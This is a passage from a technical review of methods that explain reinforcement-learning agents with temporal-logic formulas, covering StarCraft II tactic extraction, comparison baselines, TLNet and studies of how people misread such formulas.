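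Sequeira and colleagues declined to interpret the formulas for 205 games but drew conclusions from the formulas for two. They report that they used the method to discover a tactic of destroying a secondary objective and then approaching the Command Center. The second part of that tactic is a single step in one game, in which ground units targeted the siege tanks, so it provides no evidence about what the agent usually does.

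With the labels corrected, the formulas for the 205 defeats describe an agent whose ground units carry out attack-moves until no units are left. This happens in 96% of the defeats and 44% of games with random play. In 86% of the defeats and 29% of games with random play, the enemy stands between the agent's force and the Command Center, and ground units target the Command Center at the next step. These formulas are plausible, but none in the group scores above 0.70, while the best tactic in the air-attack cluster scores 10.53. The claim that the agent dies while trying to capture a secondary objective now depends entirely on the replays.

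### The unused games

Sequeira and colleagues set aside 100 games per agent but reported no results from them, so all the published rates come from games that the search used to choose the formulas.

This probably makes little difference for the strongest tactics. A tactic that is true of all 207 games in a cluster and of no random game is unlikely to fail in the next 20. It matters more for the rare tactics, but 100 games would have been too few to test them. About 27 of the expert's unused games should belong to cluster 0, and a tactic with a rate of 2% would appear in fewer than one of those on average. It would have been easy to record thousands more games with a simulator.

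### Sequence alignment in three small games

Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, look for strategies in the order of events instead of using temporal logic. They built simple versions of Pacman, the Atari game Bank Heist and a dungeon game, and trained an agent for each. Their method starts from an event that brings a large reward, such as killing a ghost, and looks for the earlier events that lead to it.

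The positive traces are the trained agent's games up to that event, and the negative traces are a random agent's games in which the event doesn't happen. If the negative traces are longer on average, the method shortens them, because a random agent that wanders for long enough will also collect most of the items. Each kind of event gets a weight equal to the difference between its frequencies in the two sets. For example, collecting a power-up has a weight of 0.8 if it happens in 100% of the positive traces and 20% of the negative ones. The method drops events with a weight below 0.1.

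Finally, the method compares pairs of positive traces with a modified version of the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. The events that two games share in the same order become a candidate strategy.

To check the results, Vadakattu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 50 times and counted how often each strategy came back. They also judged whether the strategies made sense. In Pacman, "collect a power-up, kill a ghost" came back every time. The dungeon game, in which the agent needs a key to open the door and a weapon to kill monsters, produced stranger results:

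| Strategy | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Collect the sword, kill a monster | 98% |
| Collect the key, kill a monster | 88% |
| Kill a monster, collect the key | 100% |
| Collect the key, unlock the door | 68% |
| Collect the sword, collect the key, kill a monster, unlock the door (the first three in any order) | 100% |

The method extracted the strategy of getting a key to kill a monster more often than the correct strategy for the door, even though a key doesn't help to kill a monster. The trained agent earns points for both keys and monsters, so the two often occur in the same game. A strategy that is extracted repeatedly is therefore stable, but the earlier event didn't necessarily contribute to the later one. Larger samples reduced the key's average weight for killing a monster from 0.75 with 10 traces in each set to 0.19 with 50, but it was still 0.22 with 200, well above the cut-off.

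"Collect the key, kill a monster" may still be an accurate record of what this agent tends to do. Removing the key from the dungeon would show whether it matters. If the agent kills just as many monsters without it, the key is not part of the strategy. Vadakattu and colleagues hope to transfer the strategies to other games in future work, which would be another useful test.

### A memory network for teams of agents

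Researchers at Singapore Management University use a memory network to extract strategies from teams of agents. The network stores games as patterns of actions over time. In *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 1,100 games of a StarCraft II scenario in which four siege tanks fight four others. The method divides each game into short intervals, averages the actions within each interval, and merges intervals with the same actions.

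In the resulting strategy, the tanks first move west, spread out to the north and south, move west again and turn east. Then they attack the four enemies one at a time in a fixed order. Wai and colleagues obtained this summary from one winning game and suggested that another team could follow it, but did not test this. A follow-up, *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), added a longer scenario and a survey in which people rated the explanations. These ratings are poor evidence of accuracy, because people cannot tell from a clear explanation whether it describes the network correctly.

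In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) had the tanks play by the extracted strategy, which is the same sequence as in 2023 with the enemies renumbered. Over ten runs of 1,000 games each, the tanks won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the trained team. Removing the step in which the tanks spread out lowered the win rate to 19.8%. Smaller changes to the early moves lowered it to 88.1% and 69.9%.

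This is a much more demanding test than a survey, and the summary passed it. But the scenario made passing easier. It has little randomness and lasts at most 50 steps, so a timetable such as "attack enemy 1 at steps 13 to 15" works in nearly every game. Because the timetable contains no conditions, an agent following one in Sequeira and colleagues' task could not use the map to decide whether to attack directly or fetch aircraft first. Wai and colleagues also collected games from two tasks with randomly placed objects, but they report no win rates for strategies extracted from those games.

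Equal win rates also don't prove that the two teams play alike. The experiment with the spreading step showed that it is crucial to the timetable's success. To learn whether it is equally crucial to the trained team, the researchers would have to stop the trained tanks from spreading out.

### Prediction in unseen scenarios

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot policies that write out their reasoning, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness can be assessed from observed traces, but assessing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions that show what role a reasoning step plays in producing the action. Without such interventions, formulas extracted from recorded games can be shown to be faithful only in the behavioural sense.

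Comparing a formula with the games that produced it is a weak test of whether it describes the agent's behaviour. Researchers could instead test its predictions by fixing the formula, generating new games and counting how often its condition is followed by the action it names. They should count every occurrence of the condition, because a single match is enough to make a formula that begins with "eventually" true. They should also compare the predictions with those of a simple rule, such as always expecting the agent's most common action.

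Testing the agent in new kinds of situations would be more informative than recording more games of the same kind. For example, researchers could give the trained agent Banshee aircraft at the start of a game. If it sends them to the Command Center, the aircraft alone are enough to trigger the attack. If it still goes to the Starport first, the description "once it has aircraft, it attacks" is wrong, even though it fits the recorded games.

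In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The explanations made their predictions significantly more accurate, about as much as explanations by human experts did. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call for this kind of result in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, because they think ratings of confidence or understanding measure only people's opinions.

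Interventions can also test whether the features in a formula matter. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Removing features or states identified as unimportant should make little difference. For the trained StarCraft II agent, one could delete the Starport from the network's input while leaving it in the game. If the agent then stops going to the Starport, the Starport's presence was part of why it went there.

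### Agents with planted strategies

A description that predicts an agent's behavior is useful, but it may not match the agent's actual strategy. Checking the match requires an agent whose strategy is known, such as the hand-written expert. The test on that expert was not blind, because Sequeira and colleagues used its rules to choose the features and then judged the match themselves. Yuasa and colleagues' tests with known target formulas had a similar weakness, because they designed the search to include the correct formula.

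In a fairer test, one team would write about ten different strategies and train a network to imitate each. At least one strategy should depend on something unexpected, such as the health of the agent's units. A second team that didn't know the strategies would choose the features, extract the formulas and try to match each network to its strategy. Some of the networks could differ in a single rule. For instance, if deleting rule 3 from the expert left its description unchanged, that would show the gap in the StarCraft II results without anyone having to judge how well words and rules agree.

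The closest existing experiment, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), gave 100 people explanations of Pacman agents and asked them to identify each agent's goal. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best of four explanation methods, and 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time with the others. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The results don't bear directly on temporal formulas, but they show that a test with known goals can distinguish between explanation methods that people might rate equally highly.

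Shared agents would make such comparisons easier. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) provides a benchmark based on the open-world game Crafter, three trained policies, and the code to recompute its scores. Its faithfulness measure relies on a prompted evaluator's judgement, whereas a strategy planted in the agent would provide a definite right answer.

A blind test should also include an agent with no strategy. If researchers gave the method a second set of random games in place of the agent's games, any tactic it returned would be a false positive. The scores of those tactics would show how high a score chance alone can produce, and whether a tactic found in four of 245 games is worth taking seriously.

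## How the description depends on what the agent is compared with

The description of the StarCraft II agent can change if its games are compared with a set other than the random agent's games, even though its own games stay the same. The table gives scores for four simple statements about the trained agent, first compared with the random agent and then with the hand-written expert. The scores can be calculated from the overall rates that Sequeira and colleagues published, though they made only the comparison with the random agent.

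| Statement | Trained agent's rate | Score against random agent | Score against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of its units survive | 76% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 64% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| The Command Center falls | 13% | 0.07 | 0 |
| The Command Center never falls | 87% | 0 | 0.34 |

The agent stands out for keeping units alive when it is compared with random play and for failing to destroy the Command Center when it is compared with the expert, and both descriptions are true.

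Yuasa and colleagues object to all methods that separate positive from negative traces because the explanations they produce "strongly depend on how the given data were generated". In PriTL's Frozen Lake example, Roy and colleagues got either "never enters a hole" or "enters no hole before reaching the camp" for the same full task, depending on the negative policies.

I think the objection is correct but less serious than it sounds. "Unlike a random player, this agent keeps some units alive" remains true whatever other comparisons show. It becomes misleading only if a researcher leaves out the comparison and presents the rest as the agent's strategy. The problem is more serious if the description depends on something nobody meant to compare, such as a constant in the code or the mix of maps.

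### The effect of a zero

The highest score in the StarCraft II results, 23.03, is ln(1/ε), where ε = 10^−10 replaces a rate of zero. It appears three times, each time for a tactic that is true of all 207 games in the expert's air-attack cluster and none of the 1,000 random games. If such a tactic had been true of just one random game, its score would have been 6.91.

If the random agent never satisfies a formula and the agent satisfies it at rate p, the score is almost exactly

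p ln(1/ε) − H(p),

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is at most 0.69. The first term is 23.03p and usually dominates. Among formulas with no random successes, the ranking therefore mostly follows how often the agent satisfies them, which is reasonable. The trouble comes when one formula has no random successes and another has a few.

This is the difference between the two tactics that scored 1.76 and 7.27, both from the expert's waiting cluster. In both, the ground units stay idle for 201 steps, but one starts with no Starport and the other with a defended Command Center. The tactics are true of 99 and 77 of the expert's 224 games. The next table keeps these counts fixed and shows both scores for different numbers of random successes.

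| Random successes in 1,000 games | No Starport, then idle | Command Center defended, then idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.49 | 7.27 (printed) |
| 1 | 2.37 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.76 (printed) | 1.26 |

With equal numbers of random successes, the first tactic always scores higher.

The four random games behind the printed order are suspicious. The random agent gives each unit type an idle order in a quarter of the steps. Even if the feature counts orders to all three types of ground unit, including types the agent doesn't have, it should be true in at most 58% of steps. The chance that it is true in 201 steps in a row is about 10^−48. An irregularity in the recordings or the features is a much more likely explanation than the random agent's choices.

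Because of the same constant, rare tactics can score high enough to appear in the results. A tactic that holds in 4 of the 245 expert games and none of the 1,000 random games scores 0.29, the same as one that holds in 38 expert games and 10 random games. If the rare tactic had held in one random game, it would have scored 0.03.

Recording the random games again could also change the scores. Suppose the random agent satisfies some tactic once in 2,000 games on average. About 61% of the time, a set of 1,000 games will contain no success. If the expert satisfies the tactic in 77 of 224 games, the score will be 7.27 when the random set contains no success and 1.73 or less when it contains at least one.

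A standard correction adds half a success and half a failure to the random agent's record. The two idle tactics then score 1.70 and 1.97. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 5.5 to about 0.3, which better reflects how little evidence there is from the random games about the difference.

### Maps and choices

Sequeira and colleagues compared every cluster with the same random games, which came from all kinds of maps. In the trained agent's air-attack cluster, the enemy's Starport has defenders in every game, compared with 51% of random games. This gives "the Starport is defended" a score of 0.68, the third-highest among the situation features. The feature scores high because the agent can capture a Starport only on maps that have one, not because the agent put the defenders there.

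The three features reported for the expert's waiting cluster are the absence of a Starport, the absence of defenders there, and the presence of defenders at the Command Center. All three have the same weakness, because the map largely determines them, although the agent can influence the first two by capturing the Starport.

A fairer method would compare each cluster with random games on the same maps. Those games may already exist, because Sequeira and colleagues drew 1,000 starting positions and all three agents seem to have played them. On the maps in the air-attack cluster, the Starport starts with defenders whichever agent plays, so the score for that feature would fall to zero.

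Scores for real achievements would fall too, but not to zero:

- "The agent has aircraft" scores 3.06 in the air-attack cluster. The random agent has aircraft in about 5% of all games, which is about 9% of the games with a Starport. Using the second rate gives a score of about 2.4.
- "The Command Center falls" scores 1.83 in the expert's direct-attack cluster. These maps seem to be the easy quarter, with an open centre lane and no siege tanks. If all of the random agent's wins came on such maps, its success rate there would be about 14% and the score would be about 0.9.

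Matching the maps would leave only 158 random games for the air-attack cluster, too few to estimate rare events. Running 20 random games on each map would provide 3,160.

Even with matching, the clusters still depend on what happened during the games. Suppose the random agent's games with aircraft formed one cluster, and we compared it with all of that agent's games. "The agent has aircraft" would again score 3.06, although both sets of games came from the same agent. A high score within a cluster therefore does not show that the agent differs from random play.

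Scoring all of the agent's games together avoids this. The trained agent has aircraft in at least 158 of its 900 games, or 17.6%, compared with 4.7% for the random agent. The score is then only about 0.11 per game, but over 900 games it is still overwhelming evidence that the two agents differ. After establishing that difference, a researcher can still use the clusters to describe how the agent plays. To learn when it uses the air attack, they could compare the air-attack cluster with the agent's other games. A feature such as "the Starport is defended" would be informative in that comparison.

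### Decisions that a random agent rarely reaches

Imagine an agent that always captures the Starport but then gives its aircraft random orders. With the shortest window, the condition-action template would yield three tactics for it:

- Once it has aircraft, they attack-move.
- Once it has aircraft, they move without fighting.
- Once it has aircraft, they stay idle.

All three would be true of nearly every game, because random orders soon include each kind. The ordinary random agent would satisfy each in about 5% of its games, since it rarely has aircraft. Each tactic would therefore score about 3, and the method would report one of them as what the agent does with its aircraft. The high score would come entirely from capturing the Starport, because the agent has no plan for its aircraft.

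Describing what an agent does in a situation, as opposed to how often it reaches that situation, requires comparison games that reach the same situation. Only about 47 of the random agent's games include aircraft. If a behaviour appears in none of them, the random agent's true rate of that behaviour in such games could still be as high as 6%.

Researchers could generate more comparison games by letting the trained agent play until it has aircraft and then switching to the random agent. Ten continuations from each of the 158 games would give 1,580 comparisons. This requires either the trained agent's policy or a way to repeat its recorded orders. Repeating the orders might work in StarCraft II because its engine is close to deterministic.

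With a handover, all three of the imaginary agent's tactics would score about zero. The trained agent's real air attack would score higher, because random orders would almost never produce its long runs of attack-moves.

A description can omit constraints for a similar reason. In 2026, Yuasa and colleagues used their method, TLNet, to explain a robot that pushes a block to a target. They compared 500 of its runs with 500 runs of a robot that moved at random. TLNet found the task but missed the expected rule that the gripper should not touch an obstacle. They suspect the data contained too few touches. If the random robot seldom gets near the obstacle, avoiding it doesn't distinguish the trained robot from the random one.

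TLNet's first step makes this more likely. For each condition, it calculates the shares of runs in which the condition is always, sometimes or never true. It then drops the condition if these shares are nearly the same for both robots, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. If the trained robot never touched the obstacle, the random one would have to touch it in at least about 12.5% of its runs for TLNet to keep the condition.

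### Choosing a comparison

| Comparison | What it can reveal | Main weakness | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play on the same maps | Behaviour that chance rarely produces | Few games reach later decisions | A simulator |
| Earlier checkpoint | What further training changed | Omits what the agent had already learned | A saved version of the policy |
| Rival policy | How two players differ | Omits what they have in common | A second agent |
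| Perturbed policy | Which behaviour is sensitive to changes in the agent's actions | Depends on the kind and size of the change | The policy and a simulator |
| No comparison set | Which goal would lead to the same choices | Depends on the candidate goals and the training | The policy, a simulator and at least one training run per formula |

Roy and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, as negative examples. They chose checkpoints that completed their task with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, while the positive policies had a probability of at least 0.95. For the task "enter no hole before reaching camp a", PriTL always returned "never enters a hole" and left out the camp. That result is useful to a developer who wants to know what the last part of training improved, but it describes the whole policy poorly.

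Comparing an agent with a rival would suit someone choosing between the two. However, if both use aircraft well, the comparison will not show this, and if the rival is weak, ordinary competence can look distinctive.

Yuasa and colleagues tested an extreme form of perturbation with TLNet in one capture-the-flag scenario, replacing the random runs with runs that always took the policy's least likely action. Accuracy stayed at 95%, and their measures of how concise, consistent and strict the formulas were barely changed. The choice of comparison could still affect the description, because these measures cover the formulas' form and their agreement between training runs, and two quite different descriptions could score the same. The published results for this test don't include the formulas.

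With a milder perturbation, such as replacing 5% of the agent's orders with random ones, the perturbed agent would face more of the same decisions as the original. Comparing the two could show which habits are fragile, though fragile habits are not necessarily important.

Yuasa and colleagues (2023) retrained a policy for each formula, which avoids the need for negative traces. However, this method still ranks the candidate goals against one another, and for a large game it requires by far the most computation of the available options.

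Random play on the same maps, with handovers at later decisions, seems the best default comparison. It needs no second trained agent and gives every description the same plain meaning. An earlier checkpoint is better for questions about training, and a rival agent is better for choosing between agents.

### An experiment to decide between them

A direct test would change only the comparison games. Researchers could take a network with a planted strategy, such as one trained to imitate the hand-written expert, and run the search with each kind of comparison games, keeping the search method, features and clusters the same. They could also repeat the test with newly recorded comparison games.

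They should count how many of the six rules the formulas recover and how many of the formulas reappear in the repetition. They should also include the imaginary agent that captures the Starport and then gives its aircraft random orders. Any tactic the formulas describe for using those aircraft would be a false positive.

Comparing an agent with a checkpoint or a rival can reveal only how the two differ, so counting recovered rules would be an unfair test of these comparisons. A fairer test would use pairs of agents that differ in a single rule and check whether the formulas describe that rule and little else. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would need a separate test in a smaller game.

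The objection of Yuasa and colleagues would matter little in practice if the best formulas hardly changed between comparisons. If random play with matched maps and handovers recovered more rules and produced fewer false tactics than the original random games, researchers should stop using those games as the comparison.

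## Whether people can read and use the formulas

An accurate formula doesn't help a reader who misunderstands it. Sequeira and colleagues chose temporal logic partly because its formulas are easy to translate into sentences, and many researchers call it interpretable for the same reason. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, recommends signal temporal logic because people can easily convert it into natural language.

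Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. Three of them cited research on human understanding, and none had asked anyone other than its authors to read its formulas. One formula from this literature includes the condition that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Features such as "aircraft are alive" are easier to recognise, but readers still have to work out what the operators around them mean.

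### Can readers tell what a formula guarantees?

Siu and colleagues showed 62 adults starting positions in a grid version of capture the flag. Each position came with a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. The red team stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game for blue, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases.

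The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the experiment guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that the formula guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%.

Unfamiliar symbols don't explain this result. Participants saw some formulas in symbols, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but neither the format nor the length of the formula, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference to their scores. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

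Participants usually recognised formulas that guaranteed a win, but they usually failed to notice when a formula allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. Someone reading about a StarCraft agent could make the same mistake with F(AirPresent). The formula is true even if the agent loses its aircraft as soon as it gets them, but a reader might imagine only games in which the agent attacks with them.

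A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to correct this habit by having people draw routes. To win, the agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a formula before answering that it guaranteed a win, or one losing route before answering that it did not. In one of these groups, a program also checked whether each route satisfied the formula. A control group answered without drawing routes.

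| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% |
| Drew routes, without feedback | 66% |
| Control | 62% |

The differences are not significant. The scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this question had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The main analysis seems to include 45 of the 55 participants, about 15 per group, and could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The scoring put the feedback group at a disadvantage, because anyone who gave up on drawing a valid route was marked wrong whatever they guessed.

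Participants in both experiments had a harder task than most readers of an extracted tactic, because they had to consider every plan that a formula allows. The follow-up also used formulas of 43 to 97 symbols, which are much longer than the StarCraft tactics. But the StarCraft tactics contain soft operators and come with satisfaction rates, and neither experiment tested how people understand those. The scores are therefore not enough to predict how well people would read the StarCraft tactics, but they are good reason not to assume that people would read the tactics correctly.

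### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested simpler skills in *Little Tricky Logic*. They first collected typical mistakes from 90 students, then gave short questions to two later classes and to 29 researchers who had used temporal logic. Most questions concerned a panel of red, green and blue lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The first row's figures are minimums because they count only answers that revealed a recognisable misconception.

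| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a formula is true of a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These results are more encouraging, because someone who receives a description of an agent only has to read formulas, not write them. But the formulas were tiny, all participants had some training, and even the researchers got about one translation in seven wrong.

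Many of the reading errors involved "until". The formula

U(NOT TargetCC, AirPresent)

means that the agent gets aircraft at some point and doesn't target the Command Center before then. Under the "weak" misreading, the aircraft never have to arrive. Under the "exclusive" misreading, the agent has to start targeting the Command Center once it has aircraft.

| Game | Correct reading | Weak misreading | Exclusive misreading |
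|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets aircraft, then attacks | True | True | True |
| The agent gets aircraft but never attacks | True | True | False |
| The agent never gets aircraft and never attacks | False | True | False |
| The agent attacks before it has aircraft | False | False | False |

About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made the weak mistake, which could seriously mislead someone about how an agent plays. For example, if the formula is true of 18% of an agent's games, a reader who makes this mistake will conclude that the agent attacks without aircraft in the other 82%, although it may have spent most of those games waiting.

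The English sentence "the agent does not attack until it has aircraft" doesn't solve the problem, because it can be true of an agent that never gets aircraft, and it suggests that the agent attacks once it has them.

Several students and researchers wrote formulas as if F ("eventually") referred to the first moment when part of its condition was true. This mistake matters for Sequeira and colleagues' condition-action template. Someone who reads F(AirPresent AND X(G[0,2](TargetCC))) this way will think that the agent attacks as soon as it gets aircraft, but the formula is also true if the agent leaves its aircraft idle for 100 steps and then attacks. The obvious paraphrase, "once it has aircraft, it attacks", encourages the mistake.

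The researchers' lower error rates suggest that experience helps. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches beginners to read temporal logic, but its designers have not yet studied how much players learn.

### Simplifying the formula: TLNet

TLNet, a method Yuasa and colleagues published in 2026, is meant to make formulas easier to read by shortening them. It keeps the form F(task) AND G(constraints) from their earlier method but gives each condition a weight that indicates its importance.

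TLNet is a neural network whose weights encode a formula. It receives the robustness of each condition at each step of a run and computes the robustness of the whole formula. With N possible conditions, the task and the constraint each consist of N clauses joined by AND. Each clause joins every condition and its negation by OR, with a separate weight for each. The network therefore has 4N² weights, or 256 for the eight conditions in Yuasa and colleagues' version of capture the flag. Training adjusts the weights until the output is positive for the trained policy's runs and negative for random ones. The conditions that still have a weight above zero make up the formula.

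For AND and G, TLNet replaces the exact minimum with a weighted average that is easier to train:

Σ_i w_i r_i e^(−r_i/σ) / Σ_i w_i e^(−r_i/σ).

Here r_i is the robustness of part i, w_i is its weight, and σ is 0.5. Low values count for more. A smaller σ brings the result closer to the true minimum but makes training less stable. For OR and F, the minus signs in the exponents become plus signs, so high values count for more.

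To keep the formula short, TLNet simplifies it in three ways:

- Before training, a filter removes conditions that are true about equally often in both sets of runs.
- During training, one penalty discourages the use of the same condition in both the task and the constraint. Another discourages repeating a condition in several clauses of the same part.
- After training, TLNet deletes the smallest remaining weight, rescales the others and trains again. It does this up to 34 times, but stops when the task or the constraint has only one weight left.

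The effect is considerable. In one capture-the-flag scenario, the red agent hunts the blue one. TLNet's most frequent description of the blue agent, without the weights, was

F(blue at red flag) AND G(blue at red flag OR NOT blue near red).

NN-TLI, an older method, deletes weights as long as accuracy doesn't fall. Conditions appeared 14 times in its most frequent formula, instead of three.

Yuasa and colleagues measure the quality of a description in three ways:

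- Conciseness is 1/m for a part with m conditions, averaged over the task and the constraint. A missing part counts as zero.
- Consistency compares ten training runs. For each part, it is the share of runs that produced the most common version, divided by the number of different versions. The two results are then averaged. Weights don't count.
- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D), averaged in the same way as conciseness. P is the number of available conditions and negations, C is the number of ANDs in the part, and D is the number of ORs.

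For example, if all ten runs agree on the task, but seven agree on one constraint and three on another, consistency is (1 + 0.7/2)/2, or about 0.68. This is TLNet's score for robot navigation.

The next table compares TLNet with NN-TLI, STONE (which keeps only the three largest weights), and a method that learns unweighted formulas as decision trees. The capture-the-flag results come from one of five scenarios.

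| Environment | Method | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | TLNet | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 95% |
| | NN-TLI | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 95% |
| | STONE | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 95% |
| | Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Pushing a block | TLNet | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 99% |
| | NN-TLI | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 97% |
| | STONE | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 97% |
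| | Decision tree | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Robot navigation | TLNet | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 97% |
| | NN-TLI | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 96% |
| | STONE | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 96% |
| | Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 98% |

TLNet is clearly better than the other weighted methods at producing short formulas that contain both a task and a constraint. Pruning contributes most to this. Without it, conciseness in the capture-the-flag scenario fell from 0.41 to 0.15, and accuracy fell from 95% to 78%. Removing the filter lowered conciseness to 0.29.

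However, some of the scores don't fit the definitions. In robot navigation, seven of TLNet's ten formulas had one condition in each part, which should give each a conciseness of 1, but the reported average is 0.47. In the scenario with the hunting red agent, the decision tree returned one condition in each part in all ten runs, the shortest possible formula with both parts, yet its reported conciseness is 0.12, compared with 0.39 for TLNet. An error that halved every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but it would not explain the decision tree's score.

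Strictness is also a doubtful guide to readability, because some longer formulas get better scores. With 16 available conditions and negations, a part with a single condition scores 1/16, while eight conditions joined by AND score 1/9. STONE scores low mainly because it leaves out the task or the constraint.

A more basic problem is that "always" does not have its usual meaning in these networks. Suppose a condition has a robustness of 0.5 at 100 steps and −1, the worst possible value, at one step. "Always" is then false, but the weighted average is about 0.25, so the network treats it as true. This happened in the block-pushing task, where STONE, which used the same averages, returned "the block is always at the target" in all ten runs. Yuasa and colleagues point out that no run of the task can satisfy this formula, because the task is to get the block to the target. A formula that is false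 for every run should classify only about half of them correctly, but STONE's accuracy was 97%.

Someone who reads such a formula in the ordinary way will therefore misunderstand it, even if it is short. A simple remedy would be to re-evaluate the final formula with the exact operators and report that accuracy.

In two capture-the-flag scenarios, TLNet found the same constraint: the blue agent is at the red flag, or the red agent is not at the blue flag. The weight on the second condition was 0.70 when the red agent always went for the flag and 0.56 when it sometimes fought instead. Yuasa and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how defensively the blue agent plays. That is plausible, but readers need to know how the weights work to see it, because the weights don't affect whether an ordinary OR is true.

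None of the three measures involves human readers, and Yuasa and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Shorter formulas are probably easier to read, but Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length, so that assumption needs testing.

### Asking questions and watching clips: ASQ-IT

People can also use temporal logic without reading any formulas. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people search recordings of an agent. A user uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The system turns these choices into a temporal formula and shows clips that satisfy it.

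In their main example, the agent drives on a motorway. A user who wants to see how it changes lanes can ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with the agent behind another car throughout. The formula is

lane 1 AND behind AND X(U(behind, lane 4)).

A program converts the formula into an automaton, reads forward through the recording until it finds the end of a matching clip, and then reads backward to find the start. The search takes about 0.2 seconds. The motorway form allows 30,000 different queries.

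Amitai and colleagues first let people write queries freely, then settled on menus. In a test with the game Frogger, requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too ambiguous to turn into formulas.

In the first of two studies, 40 people recruited online trained for about ten minutes and then answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions asked them to match queries with clips and with English descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions. Even with menus, some people misunderstood or ignored the temporal constraint, which specifies what happens during the clip. This mistake and confusing "behind" with "in front of" accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers.

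The second study tested whether the system helps people find a fault in an agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students saw two clips of this and proposed a cause. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects clips of important moments. An exact answer earned three points.

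| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score afterwards | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People with the exact answer afterwards | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Four of the ASQ-IT users improved their score. ASQ-IT users could test an idea by requesting the relevant situation, whereas HIGHLIGHTS users could test it only if that situation happened to be shown. Three of the four HIGHLIGHTS users whose first guesses included the right cause later rejected it for a vaguer one.

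How people worked is more informative than their scores. If the systems were equally good, a difference in exact answers at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would still occur about a third of the time. The fault also suited the form, because the menus included both of the fault's conditions. A fault that depended on speed would have been much harder to find, though three ASQ-IT users suggested causes, including speed, that the first task had not introduced.

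Clips also don't show how common a behaviour is. A user who finds four clips of an agent attacking with aircraft might think that it always does so. Satisfaction rates would show how often it does, and clips could make extracted formulas clearer. For the trained StarCraft agent's long air attack, a researcher could show the rate, some clips that satisfy the formula and some in which the agent had aircraft but didn't carry out the attack. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing formulas with example runs.

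In Roy and Huang's program for settling ties between formulas, the teacher also works from traces and plain-language questions and never has to read a formula.

### Translating formulas into English

A template can translate formulas into sentences using a fixed phrase for each operator, so the same formula always produces the same sentence. Siu and colleagues' text format worked this way, but it didn't significantly improve people's scores.

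Templates may work better when there are only a few kinds of formula. Sequeira and colleagues' method has two, so a researcher could write one sentence for each and test it on readers. The air attack, for example, could become "In 39% of these games, there was a moment when the agent had aircraft and then used them to attack-move for at least 90% of the next 101 steps". This is clumsier than "once it has aircraft, it attacks", but it keeps the percentages and doesn't imply that the attack began at once.

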